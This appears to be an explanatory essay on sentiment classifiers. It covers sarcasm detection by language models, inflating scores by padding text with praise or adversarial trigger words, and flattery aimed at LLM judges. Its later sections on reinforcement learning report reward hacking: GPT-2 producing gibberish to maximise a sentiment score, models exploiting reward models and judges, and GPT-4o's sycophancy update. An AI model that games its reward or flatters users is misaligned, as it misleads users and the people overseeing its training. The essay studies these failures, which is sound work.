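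Sarcasm often isn't recognisable from the tweet alone. When Riloff and colleagues removed the hashtags from 1,600 tweets tagged as sarcastic, their annotators judged only 713 (45%) sarcastic. Some of the others relied on a link or an earlier tweet, or weren't obviously sarcastic without the tag, such as "The most boring hockey game ever".

*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a collection of difficult tests for language models, had the same problem with a set of about 64,700 Reddit comments. Many made sense only with the image or article under discussion. To get examples that a model could understand from the text, the benchmark kept only comments with at least 100 characters and a reply, which left 679.

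The 86 SemEval tweets were also collected by hashtag, so they may be harder to classify than everyday sarcasm, which people often leave untagged because they expect readers to recognize it.

#### Annotators

Human annotators can find untagged sarcasm, but they have to guess what the writer meant. Oprea and Magdy tested how well they guess by asking Twitter users for one sarcastic and three sincere tweets of their own, then having three other people label each tweet in part of the collection. By majority vote, the annotators missed 26 of the 87 tweets (30%) that their writers had meant sarcastically. They also labelled 50 sincere tweets sarcastic, which was 45% of the tweets they gave that label.

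The annotators often disagreed with each other too. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was between 0.36 and 0.39 for each pair. Riloff and colleagues' annotators reached at least 0.80, but their task was easier because half of their tweets were random ones with almost no sarcasm, and they were told to label unclear cases "not sarcastic".

The wording of a question can also influence how annotators label a text. *Automatic Sarcasm Detection* (2016), a survey of the field, describes researchers who asked annotators for a text's sentiment without mentioning sarcasm, because they thought the word would prime people to look for it.

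#### The writers themselves

Oprea and Magdy's final dataset has 777 sarcastic and 3,707 sincere tweets, labelled by the people who wrote them, so nobody had to guess whether a tweet was meant sarcastically. The writer of each sarcastic tweet also explained the sarcasm and rephrased the message sincerely. None of the tweets has the usual sarcasm hashtags, so a dataset collected by hashtag would have missed all the sarcastic ones.

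A correct label may still be impossible to infer from the text. One tweet thanks an author "for being so entertaining" at a book signing, and it reads as sincere on its own. But the person who wrote it said the author had accused them of lying about a flight and embarrassed them in front of the audience.

This dataset has biases of its own. The writers were paid survey participants, 97% of them from the UK or the US and more than 72% under 35, and they chose which tweets to submit. They also understood sarcasm broadly, including exaggeration and rhetorical questions, which don't necessarily reverse a tweet's polarity.

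Sarcasm detectors that did well on older datasets did badly on iSarcasm. MIARN, a neural network that looks for mismatches between pairs of words, had an F1 of 0.874 on one set of hashtagged tweets. When Oprea and Magdy retrained it on iSarcasm, its F1 was 0.364, the best of the seven models they tested. The annotators scored 0.616, and labeling every tweet sarcastic would score 0.319. iSarcasm's smaller training set and lower share of sarcasm probably account for some of the drop.

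### Detecting sarcasm and getting the polarity right

A sarcasm detector predicts whether a text is sarcastic, which doesn't reveal the writer's attitude, as the 33 positive tweets in the SemEval set show. A sentiment classifier can also label a sarcastic text correctly without detecting the sarcasm. For example, it will label "Great, the battery died again" negative if "died" has a large enough negative weight.

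One could combine the two programs by flipping the sentiment label whenever the detector finds sarcasm, but this can spoil many correct labels. On the iSarcasm test, MIARN found 69 of the 87 sarcastic tweets but flagged about 292 tweets in all, so about 223 of the flagged tweets were sincere. Flipping would correct at most 69 labels and spoil every correct positive or negative label among the sincere tweets it flagged. Sarcasm made up 19% of that test. In a random sample of tweets, where it is closer to 2%, the ratio of sincere to sarcastic tweets among those flagged would be far higher.

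Researchers could test polarity more directly with the sincere rephrasings in iSarcasm, by giving a sentiment classifier each sarcastic tweet and its rephrasing and counting how often the label changes. Because the subject and the writer's attitude are the same in both versions, a change would be due to the wording. This would also answer the question about subject matter that the SemEval results leave open.

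### Language models on sarcasm and irony

General-purpose language models in wide use in 2025 were mediocre at detecting sarcasm in real posts. A lack of examples is a less convincing explanation for their errors, because these models learn from huge amounts of text that must include a lot of sarcasm.

In *RAM-SD*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested sarcasm detection on four datasets of online debates, television dialogue and tweets. GPT-4o scored an average F1 of 67.75 out of 100 across the two labels, slightly below the 70.42 of RoBERTa, a much smaller model. RoBERTa had an advantage because they had fine-tuned it on each dataset, so it could learn what that dataset's annotators counted as sarcasm, whereas GPT-4o received only a prompt.

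Their own system, built on GPT-4o, scored 77.74. It looks up three sarcastic and three sincere examples similar to the new text, uses several prompts to analyze the text from different angles, and uses a final prompt to decide. Without the examples it still scored 75.05, so most of the gain over plain GPT-4o came from splitting the analysis across prompts.

Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks for step-by-step reasoning, lowered GPT-4o's score to 55.67. *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (Schmitt, Schwerk and Lempert, 2026) shows how this can happen, using a basketball fan's tweet that it was "kind of amazing" that Denver got two players in exchange for one. GPT-4o-mini labelled the tweet correctly when it answered directly. When it reasoned first, its reasoning said that the remark could be ironic if the trade was unexpectedly good for Denver,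 and it gave the wrong label.

Schmitt and colleagues tested two models on irony in tweets. With a few examples in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini reached a weighted F1 of 0.76 (F1 averaged over the labels by frequency). Gemini 1.5 Flash reached 0.60 at best, and its main fault was calling sincere tweets ironic. With a plain prompt, it labelled nearly every tweet ironic and recognised only 6% of the sincere ones. Chain-of-thought prompting raised that to 38%. The same two models scored 0.93 and 0.95 on SST-2 with their best prompts, so a model that does well on ordinary sentiment may still do poorly on irony.

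*Commander-GPT* (2025), which deals with posts that combine text and images, reports that some prompted models took exaggeration literally and others mistook hashtags for a sign of sarcasm.

#### Exaggerated praise

Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, comes closer to testing polarity. He gave 59 inexpensive models 1,000 short posts about academic papers and five labels to choose from, including "sarcastic critique" and "genuine praise". A model that labels a sarcastic critique as genuine praise mistakes a negative attitude for a positive one.

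In one sarcastic post, the writer claims to be "deeply impressed" by a study in which two minutes of mindfulness raised exam results by 0.8 points out of 100, and calls the result robust and scalable. Of the 59 models, 48 labelled the post genuine praise and only 11 labelled it sarcastic. A second post admires a finding that holds up as long as participant 12 stays in the sample, and 47 models labelled that genuine praise too. The ContentBench project's website, *Testing LLMs for Content Analysis*, has a similar post about a citrus scent that raised cooperation in offices from 50.0% to 50.7%.

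The wording of these posts isn't negative. Detecting the criticism requires knowing that 0.8 points is a tiny improvement and that a result shouldn't depend on one participant. This is the same contrast Riloff and colleagues describe, with a weak result as the bad situation.

On a balanced set of 500 posts, the models found 52% of the sarcastic critiques on average and at least 93% of every other type. But a quarter of the models found 14% or fewer of the sarcastic critiques, and another quarter found at least 92.5%. The table also includes results on 500 harder posts, all sarcastic.

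| Model | F1 on the balanced set, averaged over five labels | Hard sarcastic posts recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.992 | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.968 | 100.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.990 | 99.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.982 | 96.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.808 | 25.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.717 | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.742 | 4.2% |

In Haman's tests from September 2025, the better cheap models detected this kind of sarcasm almost perfectly. They also scored nearly perfectly on the balanced set, where four posts in five are sincere, so they weren't calling everything sarcastic. Newer models weren't always better, as GPT-5 Nano did far worse than the older Gemini 1.5 Flash.

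The top scores are less impressive than they look because the posts are artificial. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them, and Haman kept only posts that those two models and Claude Opus 4.1 all labelled the same way. He checked the labels himself, but the test excluded ambiguous posts. Models from the same families as these three might also tend to agree with their labels, though Llama 4 Maverick, from a different company, did equally well on the hard posts.

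Two models appear in both Haman's test and Schmitt and colleagues' test, but they rank in opposite order. GPT-4o-mini was clearly better than Gemini 1.5 Flash on irony in tweets, but it recognised only about a quarter of the hard sarcastic posts, while Gemini recognised nearly all of them. Both the texts and the prompts differed, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. Either way, a developer can't assume that a model that does well on one kind of sarcasm will do well on another.

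Haman's prompt also gave the models a strong hint by listing sarcastic critique as a possible answer and describing it as positive language with an ironic tone. A company that asks only whether a message is positive, negative or neutral gives no such hint, so the same models might take more of its customers' sarcasm literally.

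## Text filled with positive words to raise its score

A word-count classifier adds up weights, so enough praise words can outweigh any complaint. Suppose a review reports that a heater caught fire and that the shop refused a refund. With the constant term included, it scores −3.3, which makes the probability of "positive" 0.04. The shop publishes only reviews that its classifier labels positive, so the customer adds the word "excellent" four times. If its weight is +1.2 (these figures are invented), then

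z = −3.3 + 4 × 1.2 = 1.5

and the probability rises to 0.82, though the review still says that the heater caught fire. Three uses would have been enough to change the label, since the sum would then be +0.3.

One-sided training data make this easier. Suppose the −3.3 comes from a classifier trained on equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. If nine in ten of the training reviews had been positive, with the same wording within each class, the constant term would be higher by the natural logarithm of nine, about 2.2. The complaint would then score −1.1, and a single "excellent" would change its label. With fewer complaints in training, words such as "fire" and "refund" are also less likely to have negative weights that offset the added praise. In the extreme case of the shop that saved only testimonials, the complaint would be labeled positive without any added praise.

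Some classifiers record only whether a word occurs, not how often. The four uses of "excellent" then count once, and the complaint stays at −2.1, or 11% positive. This can also improve accuracy on ordinary reviews. In *Thumbs up?* (Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan, 2002), a support vector machine trained on film reviews was right 72.8% of the time with word counts and 82.9% with word presence. But a customer can still raise the score by using four different words of praise.

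### Honest reviews with the same pattern

Many reviews are full of praise words even though nobody wrote them to fool a classifier. Pang and colleagues studied 1,400 film reviews, half positive and half negative, leaving out neutral ones, and noticed a common pattern they called "thwarted expectations". One reviewer writes that a film should be brilliant, praises its plot, actors and supporting cast, then concludes that it "can't hold up". Another calls a film awful and its plot terrible, then admits to having loved it.

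The first review has five expressions of praise and one short rejection, whose words aren't especially negative on their own. Pang and colleagues expected word-count classifiers to have trouble with such reviews, though they didn't measure how many errors this caused. The pattern was in their data, but recognising it requires knowing which words are about what the reviewer hoped for and which are about the film itself, and a word count discards that information.

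Pang and colleagues gave each word separate weights for the first quarter, middle half and last quarter of a review, which should help if the verdict usually comes last. Accuracy fell slightly, from 82.9% to 81.6%. Perhaps the verdict isn't reliably in the last quarter, or perhaps 1,400 reviews were too few to learn three weights for every word.

Positive words may be especially misleading in film reviews. In Turney's *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?* (2002), a program scored each phrase by how much more closely it was associated with "excellent" than with "poor", then averaged the scores over the review. It correctly classified 84% of car reviews but only 66% of film reviews. A car with good parts is probably a good car, but a film can have a good cast and plot and still be dull.

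### How much depends on single words

A fine-tuned language model receives the words in order, so it could in principle learn that "should be brilliant" is not praise. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) tested how much such models rely on word order. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and the related model ALBERT on SST-2, then randomly shuffled the words in development-set sentences that each model had labelled correctly. The models still labelled 84.0% of the shuffled sentences correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Their average confidence fell only from 0.99 to 0.96.

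The models evidently learn to use word order when the training labels depend on it, which is seldom the case in SST-2. When Pham and colleagues fine-tuned the same three models to judge whether sentences were grammatical, shuffling the words reduced accuracy to 50.7%. In sentiment classification, a person who had to label a scrambled sentence containing "thrilling" would probably choose "positive" too, and a two-label model has no way to reject nonsense.

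In a second experiment, Pham and colleagues used LIME, which hides words and measures how much the model's confidence drops, to find the word that most influenced RoBERTa's answer. They used sentences that RoBERTa labelled correctly in all five of their shuffled versions, about 65% of the development set. The sentence was always positive when the most influential word was listed as positive in a standard sentiment list, and negative 94.4% of the time when the word was listed as negative.

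Pham and colleagues conclude that one word is enough to predict the label of at least 60% of the development sentences. That estimate seems high, because only 57% of the influential words were on the list. The experiment directly supports a share closer to 0.65 × 0.57 × 0.97, or 36%, and reaching 60% requires assuming that the unlisted words work the same way. Even so, when a model relies this heavily on one word in a third of its sentences, someone who chooses the words can easily manipulate its output.

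Training RoBERTa to tell real sentences from copies with two words swapped, before fine-tuning it on SST-2, made it depend more on word order. It labelled 77.0% of shuffled sentences correctly, compared with 84.3% for the ordinary version. On intact sentences, its average accuracy was 94.2%, compared with 94.5%. A developer choosing between the two by held-out accuracy would have no reason to pick the one that depends more on word order.

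#### Added words that aren't praise

The added words don't have to express any sentiment. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for short strings of words that would change a classifier's label when placed in front of almost any review. Their main target was an LSTM, an older type of neural network that processes words in order. It was trained on SST-2, which presumably has no sentences that start with unrelated words.

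The search used the model's internal calculations to estimate which added words would make it choose the wrong label, and it excluded every word on a sentiment list. Adding three words lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, compared with 46% after one added word and 13% after ten. A different three-word string lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%, so the classifier labelled about 76% of them positive, up from 13%.

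These words probably work through accidental associations, as country names did with DistilBERT, and a search through the whole vocabulary finds the words with the strongest associations. A filter that flags suspicious amounts of praise would miss them.

An ordinary customer can't run this search without access to a model. However, Wallace and colleagues found that strings developed on one model often worked on others, so someone could run the search on their own copy of a model and share the strings. The strings look odd to a human reader. The figures come from models that newer ones were already overtaking in 2019, so they are weak evidence of how far a current classifier's performance would fall.

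### Edited reviews as a remedy

One way to remove accidental associations is to train on pairs of reviews that differ only in their opinion. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid people to edit IMDb reviews so that the opposite label applied. The editors had to keep each review coherent and make no unnecessary changes. The dataset has 1,707 edited reviews for training and 488 for testing, each paired with its original, but again no neutral reviews.

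The table shows accuracy on original and edited test reviews for three of the five model types. The word-count model is a support vector machine.

| Training reviews | Word counts: original | Word counts: edited | LSTM: original | LSTM: edited | BERT: original | BERT: edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 79.3% | 55.7% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3% | 91.2% | 62.5% | 89.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
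| 3,400, half of each | 83.7% | 87.3% | 81.5% | 92.0% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 80.4% | 59.6% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

The word-count classifier trained on original reviews did no better than guessing on edited ones. Most words in an edited review are unchanged, and some are still associated with the old label. In the original data, for example, "horror" was associated with negative reviews. If such incidental words contribute −1.5 to a review's score and its opinion words contribute −1.0, reversing the opinion to +1.0 still leaves a total of −0.5, so the classifier still labels the review negative.

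Editors had no reason to remove "horror", so in the combined data it occurs about equally often under both labels and its weight falls to around zero. The last row shows that having twice as many examples doesn't fully explain the improvement on edited reviews. Training on the combined data slightly lowered accuracy on original reviews for two of the three models.

This remedy is better suited to the strings that Wallace and colleagues found than to praise words such as "excellent". To make a negative review positive, editors most often inserted words such as "great", "good" and "best", and deleted words such as "bad" and "worst". Praise words therefore remain strong predictors in the combined data, and adding them to a review would still raise its score from a word-count classifier trained on that data, as in the arithmetic at the start of this section. Some edits leave praise words in a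 negative review, such as changing "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic". BERT could learn from those, but Kaushik and colleagues didn't test it on reviews with added praise.

#### Does the gain carry over to other data?

Kaushik and colleagues also tested their models on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets. Models trained on the mixed set did better than models trained on the same number of originals (3,400) in 14 of 15 comparisons. In the other, one model's accuracy on Amazon fell by 0.7 points. BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon, from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp and from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets.

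The comparison holds the number of reviews fixed, but not their wording. Half of the mixed set contains phrases written by hundreds of paid editors, and that variety might help a model on unfamiliar text even without the pairing. *Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels* (2019) proposes checking whether a model needs both versions of a review or only the new language. If variety is what helps, developers could get it more cheaply from ordinary reviews on several websites.

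### Favourable remarks addressed to language models

People now often use general-purpose language models as judges to score other texts. Several recent studies have tested whether irrelevant additions can raise those scores. These studies mostly concern answer quality, so they are only indirect evidence about sentiment.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, had seven models score answers to 4,500 questions on a scale of 1 to 10, with and without added remarks. Saying that the answer had been carefully revised raised the scores given by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, by 0.41 to 1.15 points, depending on the set of questions. But saying that most reviewers had found the answer helpful lowered them by 0.18 to 0.78 points. Favourable remarks changed the scores given by the larger GPT-4.1 by an average of only +0.02, excluding the two kinds of remark that tended to lower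 scores. Unfavourable remarks lowered its scores by 0.36.

Compliments to the judge also had a small effect. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added persuasive sentences to incorrect solutions to maths problems, which models scored from 0 to 5. Flattery raised the average score in 16 of 24 combinations of model and problem set. In those 16, the average increase was only 1.21%, or about 0.04 points on a score of 3.6. The most effective sentences, which appealed to the judge's past assessments, raised scores by 3.55%.

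The judge's instructions and the style of the added text also seem to matter. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025), judges with a detailed scoring guide scored almost all the altered answers lower than the originals, though some alterations were factual errors that deserved a lower score. *Style over Substance?* (2026) found that models reviewing research papers substantially preferred versions rewritten in more confident language, even though the scientific content was the same.

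These judges sometimes gave an answer a lower score after a favourable remark, so padding is less reliable against them than against a word-count classifier. None of the four studies added words like "excellent" to a complaint and asked a model for its sentiment, so how well current models would handle the heater review is unknown, though it would be easy to test.

### Company reports written for machine readers

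The best evidence that writers adapt to sentiment scores comes from finance. Investment firms use programs to score the annual and quarterly reports that US companies must file. Automated downloads of these reports grew from 360,861 in 2003 to around 165 million in 2016, or 78% of all downloads that year, according to *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a research summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

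Early programs often counted negative words from a general-purpose Harvard dictionary. In *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, Loughran and McDonald (2011) showed that almost three-quarters of the words this method counted as negative in company reports usually aren't negative in finance. They published their own list, based on reports from 1994 to 2008, and it became a standard tool. Companies wrote those reports before the list existed, so none of the text used to build the list had been adapted to it.

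Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?*, used the list's publication as a natural experiment. They estimated each company's machine readership from downloads by computers that fetched reports in large batches, then compared companies with many such downloads to companies with few. Up to 2010, the gap between the negative scores from the two word lists moved in parallel in both groups. After 2011, companies with many machine readers reduced their use of words from the new list relative to companies with few, but made no such change with words from the Harvard dictionary.

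That last comparison is the most persuasive part, because if these companies had simply had better news to report, their use of Harvard's negative words should have fallen too. The effect is small, however. A one-standard-deviation increase in machine downloads was associated with a drop of 0.1 percentage points in the share of listed words, or 50 words in a report of 50,000.

These companies removed negative words, whereas the customer with the heater added positive ones, but both edits raise the sum of the word weights. Deleting a word with a weight of −1.2 raises it as much as adding one "excellent".

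### When the classifier causes the shift

The people who wrote the company reports chose their words because of the classifier's weights. This differs from the case where a classifier trained on headphone reviews may fail on restaurant reviews, because the restaurant's customers weren't responding to the classifier. The data the classifier receives in use follow a distribution p(x, y; θ) that depends on its weights θ, so changing the classifier also changes the data. Cao and colleagues connect this to "strategic classification", the study of classifiers whose subjects adjust to them, and to Goodhart's law, roughly the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it.

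Writers who want a high score add whichever words the classifier weights most favourably. Their changes all push the score up, so the resulting errors don't cancel out in an average, unlike some of the errors from accidental distribution shift, which go in both directions. These writers start only after the classifier is in use, so testing on held-out data collected earlier can't reveal the problem.

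Retraining is less dependable too. A developer can collect restaurant reviews, retrain, and expect the next restaurant reviews to look much the same. If the developer retrains on padded complaints and the weight of "excellent" falls to 0.2, customers who notice can switch to "superb". Something similar may have happened in finance after BERT appeared in 2018. Cao and colleagues found that negative sentiment as measured by BERT then fell more among companies with more technically equipped investors. (Avoiding words on the older list might have lowered the BERT score as well, so this is weaker evidence than the 2011 comparison.)

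The developer could instead correct for the padding in advance. If every customer added four "excellents", subtracting 4.8 from the constant term would restore the original scores. But an honest customer's mildly positive review, with no padding and a score of +1.0, would drop to −3.8, or 2% positive. Honest customers would then have a reason to start padding their reviews too.

Adaptation can also change what a word indicates. *The Effects of Sentiment Evolution in Financial Texts* found that words on Loughran and McDonald's negative list became less negative over time in annual reports. Companies may have kept the listed words mainly where they were harmless, though ordinary changes in language could also explain the finding. Either way, a fixed weight for those words becomes less accurate, which is concept shift for a program that only counts words.

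Such scores stay useful because adapting has a downside for companies. If companies could make their language more positive without one, Cao and colleagues point out, investors would soon learn nothing from it. In their data, companies adapted more if they would soon need outside financing and less if they faced a greater risk of lawsuits. A customer who adds "excellent" to a complaint risks little more than embarrassment, so review scores are probably less protected than scores for company reports.

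## A language model trained to raise a sentiment score

People can search for high-scoring text by hand, for example by adding positive words to a complaint. A developer can automate this search by training a language model to raise the classifier's score. The language model writes a continuation of a given text, the classifier scores it, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring continuations more likely. After many rounds, the model may mostly write text it would hardly ever have written before training.

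### Amazon reviews as a guide to fiction

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, to raise a sentiment score. They first fine-tuned it on BookCorpus, a collection of novels, then gave it excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens from the same collection and had it add 24 tokens to each.

The classifier was trained on Amazon reviews, half of them positive and half negative, with no neutral label and no stories. The score was the log odds of "positive", which is the sum z that a classifier computes before applying the logistic function. Unlike a probability, z has no upper limit. Raising a text from 99.9% to 99.99% positive adds 2.3 points, as much as raising it from 50% to 91%, so the language model can keep raising its score by making clearly positive text even more positive.

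When trained only to raise the score, GPT-2 ended up writing gibberish unlike anything in Amazon reviews. Ziegler and colleagues print six continuations of three excerpts, and all six read "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The average score was about +8.0, or 99.97% positive.

A penalty for straying from ordinary text kept the continuations readable. Another version of the model learned from human choices instead of the Amazon classifier's score. Labellers read an excerpt with four continuations and picked the happiest. A second model, trained on 5,000 of these choices, learned to predict them, and its predictions replaced the classifier's score. On 1,024 new excerpts, labellers preferred this version to the untuned model 88% of the time, and to the version trained with the Amazon classifier 77% of the time.

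The 77% may overstate the human-trained version's advantage, because the judges worked for the same labelling company and followed the same instructions as the people who supplied its training data. But the samples do show a problem with the other version, whose stories sometimes switch to text that reads like a satisfied customer's review. In one excerpt, a character named Ailia stands up to face a man named Gunnar, and the model continues with "I love this. I love this whole room. I'm going to enjoy it."

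Seven of the nine printed samples from the human-trained version mention a smile, compared with none of the nine from the untuned model.

### A penalty for straying from ordinary text

With the penalty, training maximises

average score − β × KL(tuned model, original model)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the tuned model's writing has moved from the original's. Each text the tuned model writes has one probability under the tuned model and another under the original. The divergence is the average, over these texts, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, and it is zero if the two models are identical. For the human-trained version, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to keep the divergence near 10. A divergence of 10 spread over 24 tokens makes a typical token about 1.5 times as likely under the tuned model as under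 the original.

β sets how heavily the objective penalizes the model for diverging from the original. Suppose, using invented figures, that the original model continues a story with "They laughed all the way home" one time in a thousand and with "Love love love love love" one time in a billion. The classifier scores them +3 and +8. A model that always wrote the first would have a divergence of ln 1,000 = 6.9, so its objective would be 3 − 6.9β. A model that always wrote the second would have a divergence of ln 1,000,000,000 = 20.7, so its objective would be 8 − 20.7β.

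The best possible model doesn't write only one text. It multiplies each text's original probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. *GARDO* (2025), which deals with image-generating models, gives the resulting odds between any two outputs A and B:

odds of B against A = (original probability of B / original probability of A) × e^((score of B − score of A)/β)

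| β | Objective, always "They laughed…" | Objective, always "Love love…" | Odds under the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.9 | −12.7 | 6,700 to 1 for "They laughed…" |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −2.4 | 45 to 1 for "They laughed…" |
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 485 to 1 for "Love love…" |

The repetitive text dominates the output when β falls below about 0.36. Lowering β reduces the penalty for exploiting the classifier's errors but doesn't change the classifier or those errors.

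The penalty keeps text fluent but doesn't correct a bad goal. Ziegler and colleagues once introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the score while the penalty still favoured natural language. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write fluent, explicit text whatever excerpt it was given.

### Stories that end in weddings

Paul Christiano, a co-author of the paper, told an anecdote about a language model at OpenAI. The pseudonymous researcher janus retold it in a 2022 online post, *Mysteries of mode collapse*, introducing it as "something like this". OpenAI had accidentally over-optimised the model against a positive-sentiment score, meaning that training kept raising the score after the text had stopped improving. The model's stories all ended up at a wedding party, whatever the prompt, though the tests used only prompts from a fiction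 dataset.

The story usually reached the wedding in a way that made sense, but in at least one case the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding. Janus suggests this might be a form of power-seeking, because a section break frees the model from the constraints of the earlier text. A simpler explanation is that section breaks are common in novels, so inserting one adds little to the divergence, and the new scene can score highly immediately.

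A comment under the post suggests that the model settled on weddings because the sentiment predictor was weak and probably much more confident about weddings than about other happy events. A wedding would then be the highest-scoring continuation of any story. This fits how such scores work, because log odds measure how certain the classifier is, not how happy the scene is. A soldier's return from war may be happier than a wedding, but the scene is likely to contain words such as "war" and "wounded", which could make the classifier less certain.

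It would also explain why the prompt made no difference. If a text's score is roughly the excerpt's score plus the continuation's, the same continuation will score highest after every excerpt, as with the gibberish in the 2019 paper. The wedding stories were readable, so training probably either still included some penalty or stopped sooner.

The explanation is still a guess. Comparing the predictor's scores for wedding scenes and other happy scenes would test it, but the post reports no such comparison. It also doesn't describe the predictor's training data, so it is unclear which kinds of text were missing.

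### How optimisation finds a classifier's errors

Suppose a classifier gives a far too high score to one in 10,000 of the texts that a language model writes. A test on 1,000 random texts would miss all such errors about 90% of the time, so a developer could reasonably call the classifier reliable.

Suppose a language model writes many texts and only the one with the highest score is kept. If one text in 10,000 is an error, and errors outscore everything else, the kept text is an error 1% of the time with 100 texts, 63% of the time with 10,000, and 99.3% of the time with 50,000. Ziegler and colleagues' training runs used two million continuations.

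Reinforcement learning can reach errors much rarer than this. Each round starts from the model the last round produced, so a text that was originally one in a billion outputs can become common through a series of small changes. The original GPT-2 would almost never have written "flowed instantly easily easily easily".

This is covariate shift, because only the mix of texts changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same comparison and points out that optimisation uses the score in regions where the training data barely constrain it. The resulting errors mostly raise the score, as they do with padded reviews.

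Testing on new prompts doesn't reveal the problem. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An over-optimised model gets better at raising the score, even on new prompts, but the score no longer tracks what its developers wanted. The wedding model would presumably have scored very well on stories it had never seen.

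Later systems fail in similar ways. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model (a model that supplies the training score) that had accidentally learned to rate apologies highly. The language model apologised persistently until training collapsed. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked both the training score and a truer measure for a legal reasoning model. The training score rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the truer measure stayed near zero. Answers grew by 87 words on average, and many reached the length limit.

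### Thumbs-up feedback and GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company completed the release on April 25 and began to reverse it on April 28. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

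OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company initially assessed that the update's changes had together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. It didn't measure how much the ratings alone contributed.

Unlike a sentiment score, a thumbs-up records whether a user liked a reply, and people can like replies that aren't positive in tone. OpenAI reports that the model also validated doubts and fuelled anger. A sentiment classifier would probably have given some of those replies low scores.

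The errors differ too. The Amazon classifier was simply wrong about the gibberish, which isn't positive. The users who gave a thumbs-up to an agreeable reply may well have meant it, but liking a reply isn't the same as benefiting from it. More accurate predictions of users' ratings would therefore not have solved the problem, whereas a better sentiment classifier could have given the gibberish a low score. (Both kinds of error can occur together, since a program that predicts ratings can also be wrong about unfamiliar replies.)

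In all these cases, routine checks can look good. OpenAI's standard tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and released the update.

### Do penalties or better reward models prevent it?

The KL penalty is still in textbooks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives essentially the same objective as Ziegler and colleagues, and warns that a model trained on the score alone may exploit the score's errors. But some developers have dropped the penalty, especially for tasks such as mathematics, where a fixed rule can check the answer.

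Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared training with and without it. They also tested gradient regularisation, which steers training away from solutions where a small change in the model's internal numbers would change the score sharply. The idea is that when a score is wrongly high, slightly different text would often score much lower.

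The table shows three of their experiments, on small models from the Qwen 2.5 family. In the first, a reward model scored answers to general requests, and the figures show how often another language model preferred those answers over reference answers. For the other two, the figures show accuracy on school-level maths problems. During training, a fixed rule judged the answers in one and a language model in the other.

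| Training | General requests, reward model | Maths, fixed rule | Maths, language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 44.2% | 52.1% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 44.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 59.2% | 56.2% | 67.8% |

The penalty made the largest difference with the language-model judge. Without the penalty, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. In runs with such a judge, Ackermann and colleagues saw models add needless brackets and HTML tags that misled it. The fixed rule is much harder to exploit. With that rule, the penalty lowered accuracy by about eight points in the experiment shown, but made almost no difference for a larger model.

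Gradient regularisation did best in all three, but Ackermann and colleagues warn that it could favour a broad region of wrongly high scores. They didn't encounter one. Weddings might be such a region, since many different wedding scenes would presumably score highly.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that developers should improve the score itself, because a KL penalty only limits how far a model can move towards the score's errors. More training data for the reward model helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a much larger model in place of human judges. The best achievable improvement in true quality was roughly proportional to √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons.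 If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the improvement by only 40%.

Their theory also implies that the safe amount of divergence grows with ln M, where M is the amount of data, so 500 times as much data would raise it by only about 6.2. They selected and reweighted existing responses instead of training a model by reinforcement learning, and a model trained that way might behave differently.

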